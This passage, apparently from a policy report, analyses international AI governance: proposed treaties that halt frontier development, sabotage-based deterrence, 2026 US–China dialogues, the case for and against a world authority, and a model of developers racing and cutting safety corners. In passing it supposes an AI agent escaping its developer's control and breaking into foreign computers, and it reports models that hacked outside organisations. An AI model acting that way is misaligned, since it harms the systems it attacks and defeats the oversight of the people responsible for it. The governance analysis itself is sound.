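The most serious objection is that enforcement could start a war. Scher and colleagues reply that force is a last resort, and that stating this openly makes the threat more credible and force less likely to be needed. Their precedents include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

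Those precedents show that strong states will attack the nuclear programme of a weaker one, but they are weak evidence of what would happen if China thought it had found a secret AI project in Nevada. Bombing it would mean attacking a nuclear power, probably on disputed intelligence. Barnett argues that leaders frightened enough to restrain their own AI would probably be frightened enough to enforce the rules on others. That may be true when they sign the treaty, but the threat of attack is most needed later, if one government has stopped being afraid and the other must decide whether to fight.

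Scher and colleagues admit that they cannot predict how well the treaty would prevent secret projects. They rely on overlapping methods, including protection and asylum for whistleblowers, who might fear superintelligence. They also considered destroying the world's AI chips, after which anyone who broke the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this so that people could keep using existing AI, and accepted that a violator would then need much less time.

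*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a verified pause between the United States and China from 2035 to 2040. Both countries gain from the pause, but each still has an incentive to advance secretly. When the two are level and one advances secretly, the other has less time to respond. A small gap between rivals may therefore make a treaty easier to negotiate but harder to keep. In the model, cheating becomes less attractive when both sides do safety research at the same rate.

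### Lost benefits and an uncertain end

A halt that lasted decades would delay any cures and discoveries that more capable AI might have produced. Scher and colleagues concede this, and also that industry would suffer losses and America would lose its lead. They reply that people would keep today's models and could still develop specialised ones. The strength of that reply depends on how much of AI's future value requires general systems, which nobody can measure yet.

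Some critics would rather steer AI than stop it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that developing kinds of AI that favour defenders may be more feasible, and that joint safety research might succeed where limits fail. Scher and colleagues support defensive technology but doubt it would be enough. Some weapons, perhaps including biological ones, may always be cheaper to use than to defend against, and even where defenders could eventually win, attackers may get the new tools first.

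Another alternative is a short pause in which AI does the alignment research. Scher and colleagues answer that early AGI may be too weak to solve alignment, and that building a stronger system before alignment is solved would be riskier. They accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they want a treaty that can last longer in case that is too short.

Their draft therefore has no end date. The treaty might end once alignment researchers had several years of success, experts agreed that the researchers' methods would work on a superintelligence, and states had set up controls on misuse and a jointly monitored AI project. These conditions are imprecise, and the treaty's articles do not include them.

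Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed agreements on weapons and the environment, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement, and found that none sets conditions under which its purpose is complete and it ends. He argues that an AI treaty would need such conditions more than most, because its members would be giving up large benefits and might soon change their minds about the risk. He proposes a five-year term, during which a new organisation would work out when it would be safe to raise the compute limit. A member could leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. He chose four months because the fastest frontier data centre took about that long to build, so members could respond if an outsider started to catch up.

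The two proposals differ most in what happens if governments disagree. Under the MIRI draft, the limits stay until both the United States and China agree to lift them, so either government can keep them in place. Under Finke's proposal, the treaty ends after five years unless the members accept the new conditions or agree to a two-year extension. Governments would probably find Finke's treaty easier to sign, but one that wanted to resume the race could reject every set of conditions and wait for the treaty to end.

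## Agreements between rivals without a common authority

The MIRI draft and Finke's treaty would both put all advanced AI under a single agreement. Under a looser arrangement, states could sign separate agreements on separate problems, keep those that served their own interests, and threaten one another to prevent the worst behaviour. This arrangement would have no common authority, so states wouldn't have to decide who controlled one.

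### Many overlapping institutions

Political scientists use the term "regime complex" for a set of institutions that govern the same broad subject with no hierarchy among them. AI already has one. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, cite an earlier study that counted more than a hundred institutions, most of them in Europe.

*Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) reviews a book by Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI law. Maas sees promise in this patchwork because separate bodies can experiment and learn from one another, and because they suit a world whose states want different things. He doubts that states can ban AI techniques, since most also have harmless uses. He thinks bans on particular uses have a better record, and that a ban on AI in nuclear command is gaining support.

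The patchwork also avoids a weakness of the Baruch Plan, in which a dispute over one part held up all the others. Weak agreements can grow stronger. Chesterman points out that human rights law began with commitments that many states could accept because they demanded little.

He still finds Maas too hopeful. The United Nations estimated in 2024 that only the G7 members had joined all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while about a hundred states had joined none. Government experts have met every year since 2017 to discuss autonomous weapons, and still disagree about what counts as one. The states most able to use such weapons have been the least willing to accept even non-binding commitments. If that pattern holds for advanced AI, a regime complex will mostly restrain countries with little advanced AI capability.

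Private companies are another gap. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN members committed to making their digital laws comply with international law, but only "call[ed] on" technology companies to respect human rights. Chesterman thinks states still have great power over these companies, for example through export controls on chips, but that the companies decide what to build, how fast and with what safeguards.

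### What self-interest can support

An agreement that nobody enforces lasts only while each party would rather keep it than break it. Some agreements about AI could meet this condition. If an American AI agent escaped its developer's control and broke into Chinese computers, Beijing might mistake the accident for an attack. Both governments would then gain from a quick, believable explanation. They could also share methods for testing models for dangerous abilities, as long as the tests revealed little about their own systems.

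Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua University, argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical cooperation of this sort should accompany competition. *America First Meets Safety First* reaches a similar conclusion on the basis of American interests. Washington can delay but not indefinitely prevent China's access to computing power, and a tenfold increase in computing power improves performance much less than tenfold, so the United States cannot count on outspending China forever. If China will have very powerful AI anyway, Americans are better off if that AI is safe.

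A limit on how capable AI may become is much harder to sustain without a common authority, because each country might gain by cheating and the rivals would have to punish cheating themselves.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, set out a way to do this. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They called their approach Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state seemed close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start with spying and covert interference, move on to cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres as a last resort.

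Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that this already roughly described the world, because large AI projects are easy to attack and rivals have strong reasons to attack them. To make the stand-off more stable, they wanted governments to state clearly how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough to distinguish ordinary work from a bid for dominance. The "Protective Actions" in the MIRI draft rest on a similar threat, but the draft also sets numerical limits that help to show when someone has violated it.

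The analogy with nuclear deterrence is weaker than the name suggests. Suppose a state would gain *G* if its bid for dominance succeeded and lose *L* if a rival stopped it, and that the rival has a chance *q* of stopping it. The bid is a bad gamble only if *q* × *L* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *G*, or

*q > G ÷ (G + L)*

| Size of the loss | Chance of being stopped that is needed to deter the bid |
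|---|---|
| 100 times the gain | 1% |
| Equal to the gain | 50% |
| A tenth of the gain | 91% |

Nuclear retaliation could destroy a country, so even a small chance of it deters. Sabotage of an AI project mainly destroys computers, which the owner can replace, while the prize for completing the project might be control of the world. To deter the project, a rival would therefore need a high chance of stopping it. The rival would have to notice the project in time, be willing to risk a war and then carry out the sabotage successfully. If each of those steps had an 80% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be only 51%. A state would see a much larger potential loss if it expected sabotage to lead to nuclear war, but then the main deterrent would be the fear of war, which the saboteur would share.

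Critics have focused on the first step. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that states can see too little of one another's progress to know when to act. David Abecassis of MIRI objected that the proposed trigger, AI taking over AI research, was too vague and would come too late. An intelligence explosion driven by better software would make both problems worse, because from the outside it might look like a data centre operating normally. The threat of attack also gives each side a reason to hide its projects, which makes mistakes more likely.

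A defender could answer that frightened states will threaten one another whatever anyone recommends, and that clear warnings are safer than unstated ones. That is a good argument for discussing red lines in advance, but as of early December 2026 the United States and China had not publicly agreed on any for AI development.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American officials now use "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that President Trump prefers the term and that the White House said China had agreed to use it. The Chinese account of the same talks uses "artificial intelligence". The new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" therefore covers AI of every kind, and its name doesn't mean that the two governments have agreed on anything about machines that far exceed human ability.

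Their previous official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, went poorly. Brookings calls them a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that Beijing treated the talks mainly as a way to steady the wider relationship, while Washington treated them as a matter of national security and technology. More than two years passed without another round. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a new dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026.

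On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that the US and China notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (ABC News, *Bessent*, 2026). The talks left out controls on chip exports, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Leaving them out probably made a deal easier to reach, but those controls are the main way Washington slows Chinese AI.

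After a summit in Washington five days later, both governments announced the dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. According to the Chinese release, in Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), the next round would take place in November, and the two armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

The channel has made little progress since it was announced. Bessent said on 10 November that the countries also expected to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). But the US government broadcaster VOA, citing Reuters, reported days later that the channel was not yet working and that senior officials were still contacting one another directly. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November,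 but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The governments also have not said which incidents they would have to report, so either could leave one unreported without clearly breaking its commitment.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes that agreement. In the Chinese state media account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says AI must always remain under human control, which is broader and even less specific.

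The Shenzhen understanding covers more than an earlier one from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But both governments put the earlier one in writing. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the new one would work or how anyone would monitor it. "Involved" could mean that an officer chooses the target, or only approves a machine's choice within seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine unless governments define which decisions must stay in human hands.

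Back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would also set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what they would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

The technological rivalry continued. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and Beijing objected. The two governments have moved slowly even on easier subjects. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the Board of Trade they created after their May summit did not meet until 13 November.

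### Rival groups and the United Nations

On 15 November the State Department announced that the United States and nine partners had signed the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains. The partners are Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, all members of Pax Silica. They promised to cooperate against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, and to protect the ports, power supplies and networks that the industry needs. Taiwan and the Netherlands did not sign, despite their importance to chipmaking.

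A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, responded that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang announced China's own proposal, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters planned in Shanghai. It would admit any sovereign state, regardless of whether the state was a democracy or respected human rights, and its main purpose would be to spread access to AI to countries that lack it.

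WAICO was still a proposal in June 2026, when Guey and colleagues compared it with 14 other AI institutions and agreements. They scored each out of five, with one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. WAICO scored one, the UN's panel and dialogue scored three, and the European Union's AI Act scored five. A second index subtracted each body's emphasis on rights and safety from its emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness. WAICO scored +2, the AI Act −2 and the UN bodies zero. The researchers, most of whom work at Tsinghua University, assigned the scores themselves, but the differences are large enough that changing some individual scores would not remove the contrast.

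Guey and colleagues see WAICO as a case of "competitive regime creation", in which dissatisfied states build a new institution to contest the rules of existing ones. This complicates the argument for overlapping institutions, because competing forums can learn from each other but also let a government join whichever one has the weakest requirements.

The United Nations is the only place where nearly all states already meet. It has created an International Scientific Panel on AI, which first convened in July 2026, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence and governments discuss it at the dialogue, but neither can make rules. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) argues for a much stronger system centred on the United Nations, on the grounds that fragmented governance obstructs cooperation. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation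 Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) predicts that American hostility to global governance will increase China's influence in international organisations, though the organisations themselves may lose influence.

| Agreement or body | What it asks of governments | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue | Hold talks on risks and benefits | Any duty to change policy |
| Incident channel | Warn each other of serious incidents | A definition of an incident; a working channel in mid-November |
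| Shenzhen understanding | Keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI | A written text; any means of checking |
| San Francisco Declaration | Cooperate against theft, smuggling and supply disruptions | China, Taiwan and the Netherlands |
| WAICO | Nothing yet | Members, a budget and voting rules, as of June 2026 |
| UN panel and dialogue | Consider evidence and discuss policy | Power to make or enforce rules |

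### Who wants to slow down

None of these agreements limits how capable AI may become, and neither leading government has asked for such a limit. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. He called the technology "almost completely good", but with "some bad elements" that people had to watch. These remarks are hard to reconcile with his joint guardrails, unless he objects to international bodies but not to a private bargain with Xi.

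Beijing has rejected a slowdown too. Xi's call for human control of AI is compatible with building it as fast as possible. China also has a strategic reason to refuse a pause now, since it would preserve the American lead while American chip controls stayed in place.

Some of the strongest calls for restraint have come from the AI industry. An open letter in July 2026 called for pacing AI progress. That month, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had hacked outside organisations. Anthropic wants a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" as soon as possible, according to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. OpenAI's chief scientist has also written in favour of coordinating to slow down.

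Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first, which a company can take alone, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Coordinating the pace is harder, because each company needs assurance that its competitors are slowing down too, and an agreement among competitors to hold back products could break competition law. Such an agreement would also leave Chinese developers free to catch up unless Beijing joined in.

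Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, published another warning on 22 November. He wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people, and urged researchers to leave the "default path". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared his essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, a position much closer to MIRI's than to the government's.

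### The distance to an inspectorate

An inspectorate needs a rule precise enough for violations to be identified, a list of the places where violations could occur, and staff with a right to enter them. The agreements of 2026 provide none of these. The incident channel comes closest, because it would carry information between the two leading AI powers, but each government would report on itself and choose what to reveal, so the channel would not expose a secret project.

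If American and Chinese experts exchanged test methods and agreed on how to measure a dangerous ability, their governments could later use that measure to set a limit and let each other check some of the results. A written definition of a reportable incident would also help, because each government could at least tell when the other had failed to give a warning. Both steps seem possible without a world authority or much trust. Registering data centres and admitting foreign inspectors would require far more trust, and neither government has publicly proposed it.

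Journalists have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. The two governments did not accept extensive inspections of each other's missile sites until the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of December 1987, 24 years later. At the same pace, inspections of AI would begin around 2050, also the Forecasting Research Institute's date for human-level AI. Governments could move faster, especially after a disaster.

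## Whether a world authority would be safer than rivalry

The slow progress towards an inspectorate matters only if a stronger authority would make people safer. Supporters fear that rival states will build something that destroys civilisation, while opponents fear a global tyranny with nobody left outside to end it. AI makes both fears more plausible because it could be both the dangerous technology and the means of policing it.

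### Problems that rivals may be unable to solve

Bostrom's 2005 paper on singletons lists four problems that may have no solution in a world of many independent powers. Two, familiar from the AI debate, are arms races and the risk that the winner will use its lead to harm or exploit everyone else. The other two concern the far future. Rival groups might race to settle space and use up its resources on the way, as a model by the economist Robin Hanson predicts. Competition might also favour ways of life that nobody would choose, which a singleton could prevent by changing what competition rewards.

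Bostrom makes a more urgent case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) and some grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons were not a black ball, because they need several kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, which are hard to make. But nobody knew this when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If a bomb had needed only glass, metal and a battery, anyone could have destroyed a city.

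The argument runs as follows.

1. Technological development will continue, because stopping it everywhere is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe.
2. The present world is "semi-anarchic". States cannot reliably stop every crime, no institution can make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.
3. Some future technology might make devastation extremely likely under these conditions. Bostrom sets the threshold at the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.
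4. Secrecy, control of materials and better screening of people would not stop every such technology. Halving the number of would-be destroyers might reduce the risk from easy weapons by only 5% or 10%, since very few of them may be enough.
5. A general defence therefore requires extremely effective policing within states and strong governance above them.

The defence needed depends on the type of danger.

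| Danger | Bostrom's example | What would control it |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals can cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs that anyone can make | Preventive policing in every country |
| A few powerful actors gain from a destructive or reckless act | A nuclear first strike that prevents retaliation | Global governance |
| Millions of people each do a little damage | Much more severe global warming | Global governance and ordinary regulation |
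| A useful technology has a hidden fatal flaw | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, if nobody less careful follows |

Bostrom puts a race to superintelligence in the second group. A leading developer might have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless. Controlling that race would require agreement among a few governments and companies, not the surveillance of everyone. But AI would move into the first group if people could train or run a dangerous model on ordinary computers, which could happen as algorithms improve. The case for intrusive policing of AI is therefore weak as long as dangerous systems need huge data centres.

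Bostrom describes what such policing might look like. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones, around their neck. AI would review the recordings and pass anything suspicious to human officers, who could question the wearer or send a drone. At $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output if it covered everyone.

Bostrom does not recommend building it. He regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also does not judge whether the benefits of surveillance and global governance outweigh their dangers overall. He claims that the hypothesis gives people a reason to want both surveillance and global governance, and that this reason grows stronger as the hypothesis becomes more probable.

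### Tyranny with no outside world

Kant feared that a universal monarchy would be both oppressive and weak. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so a "soulless despotism" would eventually collapse into anarchy. He objected to a single monarch, not to a world republic. The weakness he described was also a kind of safeguard, since a distant ruler could not control everyone forever, but cheap automated surveillance would make distant subjects much easier to control.

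The economist Bryan Caplan gave the modern version of the argument in "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). He asks why the worst tyrannies of the twentieth century ended. Nazi Germany lost a war. The Soviet Union and Maoist China were most secure when their people were starving, so failure alone did not bring them down. They changed because new leaders were less willing to continue their predecessors' policies. Nikita Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping moved China towards a market economy, and Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms escaped his control.

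Caplan thinks these leaders softened largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could cut itself off from such comparisons, but it would then fall behind its rivals and might eventually lose to them. A totalitarian world state would not face this dilemma, because its officials would see no better society elsewhere and the state could stagnate without losing to a rival.

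His account is plausible but, as he acknowledges, rests on very few cases. North Korea, which he mentions as a "hermit kingdom", doesn't fit it well. One family has ruled the country for three generations, since 1948, despite a much richer and freer neighbour across the border. Outside examples can undermine a tyranny, but they don't always do so within a lifetime.

Ilya Somin, a legal scholar, adds in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* that people could not "vote with their feet" against a world government. Emigration now lets some people escape a bad government and pressures governments that want to keep their workers. Somin supports globalisation, so his objection is not a nationalist one.

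### Fear as a route to world government

Caplan also worries that exaggerated fears of disaster could persuade people to accept a world government that itself proves disastrous. He imagines a global environmental agency gradually taking over national economic policy, because almost all economic activity affects the environment. An AI authority could expand in the same way once most industries depend on AI.

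The investor Peter Thiel has made a similar argument in religious terms. In a June 2025 interview with *The New York Times*, he suggested that the Antichrist would take over the world by talking constantly about catastrophe, including catastrophe caused by AI, and offering control as the remedy. He thinks the likely result is a tyrannical one-world state that also halts technological progress.

This is a claim about how a tyrant might gain support. It isn't evidence about whether the danger is real, because a tyrant could exploit a true warning as easily as a false one. Fear of nuclear war did lead Bertrand Russell to propose threatening the Soviet Union into a world government, which is close to what Thiel describes. But so far, fear has more often produced institutions that were too weak than too strong. The two world wars led only to the League of Nations and the United Nations, and neither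 could govern its members.

### Decay with nothing to replace it

A world government might also fail without becoming cruel. In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson points out that many complex systems deteriorate with age. Programmers add features to software until its parts depend on one another so heavily that it becomes too hard to change, and someone eventually has to rewrite it from scratch. Legal codes grow more tangled in a similar way. Older firms grow more slowly, industries with only a few firms innovate less, and empires rise and fall.

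In most of these cases something else takes over, as when a new firm replaces an old one or a neighbouring state absorbs a declining empire. A world government would have no replacement, so its decay could harm everyone. Bostrom makes much the same point about a bad singleton. If one state adopts a ruinous economic system today, other states may overtake it, intervene or supply it with better technology and ideas. If the whole world made the same mistake, there would be no other states to do this.

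Hanson presents decay as a risk to investigate and asks whether a very simple and modular government might avoid it. A world government may be no more like old software than like an economy, which can keep renewing itself under one set of laws. Whether it would decay probably depends on how much it tries to run.

His other worry is the opposite one, a world government that works well but has bad values. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he calls this the most worrying case he had missed. A competent tyranny could pursue the wrong goal indefinitely, while a decaying one might at least collapse. *Dangers of Competent Governance* adds that weak government may have helped cultures improve in the past by leaving them to compete. Better administration would therefore answer the argument about decay but could make lasting tyranny more likely.

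### Would limits written beforehand hold?

One reply from supporters of a world authority is that it need not make the world uniform. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately preserve different societies within it. People in a badly run region could then compare it with a better one and perhaps move there. This would answer part of Caplan's, Somin's and Hanson's objections as long as the central authority remained good. But the authority could also abolish these differences, and would be most likely to do so if it turned bad, which is when people would need them most.

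Federal limits offer more protection if the member states keep real power. In Wendt's world state, for example, they could keep their own armies, which could resist a central government that ignored its constitution. AI could weaken this protection. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who could refuse to carry out their orders. If AI systems did this work, there would be far fewer people who could defend the constitution.

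AI would not automatically solve a tyrant's other problems. Caplan doubts that better surveillance of the public would have made Soviet rule last longer, since by the end jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep people afraid. The danger to the regime came from secret sceptics at the top. He expected that brain scans, genetic screening or longer lives for dictators would remove that danger. An AI that analysed everything officials wrote and said might do so sooner. A ruler could also leave instructions to an AI that would never age or stop following them, which might end the problem of succession.

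AI could also protect the limits on a world authority's power. Developers could train an AI to refuse unconstitutional orders, much as MacAskill's plan allows for a rule against loyalty to any one country or person. This would be a stronger safeguard than a written constitution if nobody could retrain the AI in secret. Otherwise, the rule would last only as long as the people controlling its training respected it.

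Expiry dates often fail when the people who must enforce them have lost their independence. The Enabling Act of 1933 let Hitler's government make laws without parliament for four years. By the time it ran out, parliament contained only Nazis and their supporters, who renewed it in 1937 and again in 1939. The United States did accept a smaller share of the votes under Intelsat's permanent agreement, but its partners were independent countries that could put pressure on it by building their own satellites. Members disarmed by an AI authority could not put similar pressure on it. An expiry date would be more effective if the authority's systems stopped working that day unless several governments acted to renew them.

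Bostrom suggests a similar arrangement for surveillance, in which several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. He thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to such a design but leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve it. He calls a surveillance system built for emergencies and kept in reserve "turnkey totalitarianism", because someone could later switch it on.

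The most convincing reply is to have several governments check one another, since each would have its own reasons to resist a takeover. MacAskill's kill switches and the American and Chinese vetoes in the MIRI draft both work this way. However, such checks protect the governments that hold them better than they protect anyone else. Two superpowers that could stop each other might still agree to dominate the rest of the world.

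A world authority cannot reliably stop a leading state from building a dangerous AI if that state can block action against itself. But if no state can block it, the authority is closer to the singleton that Caplan fears. This conflict is less severe if the authority has a narrow task. An authority that could switch off large data centres but had no army or police would be much easier to resist than a general government. Bostrom's argument supports only this kind of narrow power, which would have to prevent catastrophes but not manage everything else.

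### Rivalry under the same test

The dangers of a central authority do not show that rivalry is safer, because "there are also risks of anarchy", as Hughes (2008) said in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, a talk to researchers who study catastrophes.

One risk of rivalry is that the winner of a race to AGI could gain a decisive strategic advantage and become a world government without having agreed to any limits. Bostrom raised this possibility with Caplan, who answered in a footnote that modern communications make it highly implausible that anyone could keep a breakthrough to themselves for long enough. Recent leads in AI have lasted only a few months, which supports Caplan. But a fast intelligence explosion would make his answer much weaker, because a few months might then be enough to gain a decisive advantage.

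Caplan also assumed that any world government would begin democratically. Its founders could try to design safeguards, whereas a victorious company or dictator would have little reason to accept any. Bostrom asked him whether a democratic world government might protect against a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replied that the democratic government might later turn totalitarian, leaving no free country outside it. His reply is persuasive if independent states would otherwise survive, but much less persuasive if a single winner would otherwise take control of the world.

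Rivalry could also become less effective at undermining tyrannies, even if nobody won. Caplan's hermit kingdom falls behind because frightened people hide bad news and produce too few new ideas. With capable AI, an isolated regime might do its research without free scientists and keep up with its competitors. Caplan also warns that a world divided among a few totalitarian states could be nearly as stable as one ruled by a single totalitarian state, since none would set an attractive example for the others.

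### Two probabilities

Caplan and Bostrom agree more than their conclusions suggest, and differ mainly over how likely totalitarianism and other catastrophes are. Caplan accepts that a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity would otherwise be doomed, and Bostrom acknowledges that a project to prevent catastrophe might make totalitarianism more likely.

Caplan gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and last for at least 1,000. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of countries does not fall, and rises to 25% if only one country remains.

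These figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of his chapter, where he says world government seems likely to emerge over a few centuries. If "likely" means more than 50%, a 25% risk under one government makes the overall risk more than 12.5%. For the overall risk to be 5%, the chance of a single world government can't be much above 20%. He admits the numbers involve a lot of guesswork, but they help show what the argument depends on.

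A world authority is the safer choice if

*fall in the chance of catastrophe > b × rise in the chance of lasting tyranny*

where *b* is how bad lasting tyranny is compared with the catastrophe. The first row below uses Caplan's figures. The others are illustrations, in which a winner of the race would become a lasting tyrant half the time.

| Assumption | Lasting tyranny under authority | Lasting tyranny under rivalry | Fall in catastrophe needed if *b* = 1 | If *b* = 2 |
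|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent states survive | 25% | 0.1% | 25 points | 50 points |
| One-in-five chance that rivalry ends with a single winner | 25% | 10% | 15 points | 30 points |
| Same, and safeguards halve the authority's risk | 12.5% | 10% | 2.5 points | 5 points |
| Even chance of a single winner | 25% | 25% | None | None |

The result depends heavily on whether rivalry would last. In the first row, people would need to expect a very large reduction in catastrophes before they accepted a world government. Toby Ord's estimate implies an 84% risk over 1,000 years. At that level, an authority that removed about a third of the risk would be worth having if *b* were 1. If the risk were only 10%, even an authority that prevented every catastrophe would not be worth having.

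Setting the value of *b* requires moral as well as empirical judgement. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. A thousand years of tyranny would be much worse than Bostrom's minimum level of devastation, which civilisation could survive.

The evidence about catastrophe is no more precise than the evidence about tyranny. Bostrom reports that President Kennedy put the chance of the Cuban missile crisis leading to nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. He also cites an estimate that nuclear war between the superpowers was more likely than not during the Cold War. But Kenneth Waltz and the political scientist John Mueller considered the risk consistently very low. Since scholars still disagree about the odds of nuclear war after decades of living with the danger, nobody should expect precise odds for superintelligence.

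One response to this uncertainty is to wait for better evidence. Caplan thinks history shows that people underrate moderation and inaction, because many problems once thought intolerable turned out to be less bad than the cure. Bostrom objects that institutions take years to build, while a new danger might come with only days of warning. He adds that a system designed in calm conditions could be less oppressive than one built by frightened governments in a crisis. For AI, Barnett recommends early preparations such as tracking chips. These would not require watching the public or giving anyone a monopoly of force, so the risk of lasting tyranny should be far below Caplan's 25%. They would mainly help with dangers that require a lot of hardware, and would do little about a model that anyone could run at home.

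## How coordination would change the pace and direction of AI development

How much an authority over AI would reduce the risk of catastrophe depends on how it changed AI development. Coordination could affect how careful developers are about safety, how fast AI advances and which abilities arrive first. These effects can conflict. With fewer rivals, a joint project might be more careful but also reach AGI sooner.

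### Why racing developers cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins.

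Only the winner's precautions affect the outcome. If the winner chose safety level *s*, its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

| Outcome | Payoff to a team |
|---|---|
| It wins and its AI works | 1 |
| A rival wins and the rival's AI works | 1 − *e* |
| The winner's AI causes a disaster | 0 |

Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each of the *n* teams has a random skill level between 0 and *µ*. When *µ* is large, differences in skill mostly decide the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

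The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. All teams then choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. It stops cutting corners when the gain equals the loss:

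*s* × *e* ÷ *µ* = 1 ÷ *n*, so *s* = *µ* ÷ (*e* × *n*)

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − *µ* ÷ (*e* × *n*), or zero if *µ* is at least *e* × *n*. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a *µ* of 1, each team chooses a safety of one half and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. The table shows the formulas' results for all three levels of knowledge, with *µ* at 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
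|---|---|---|---|---|
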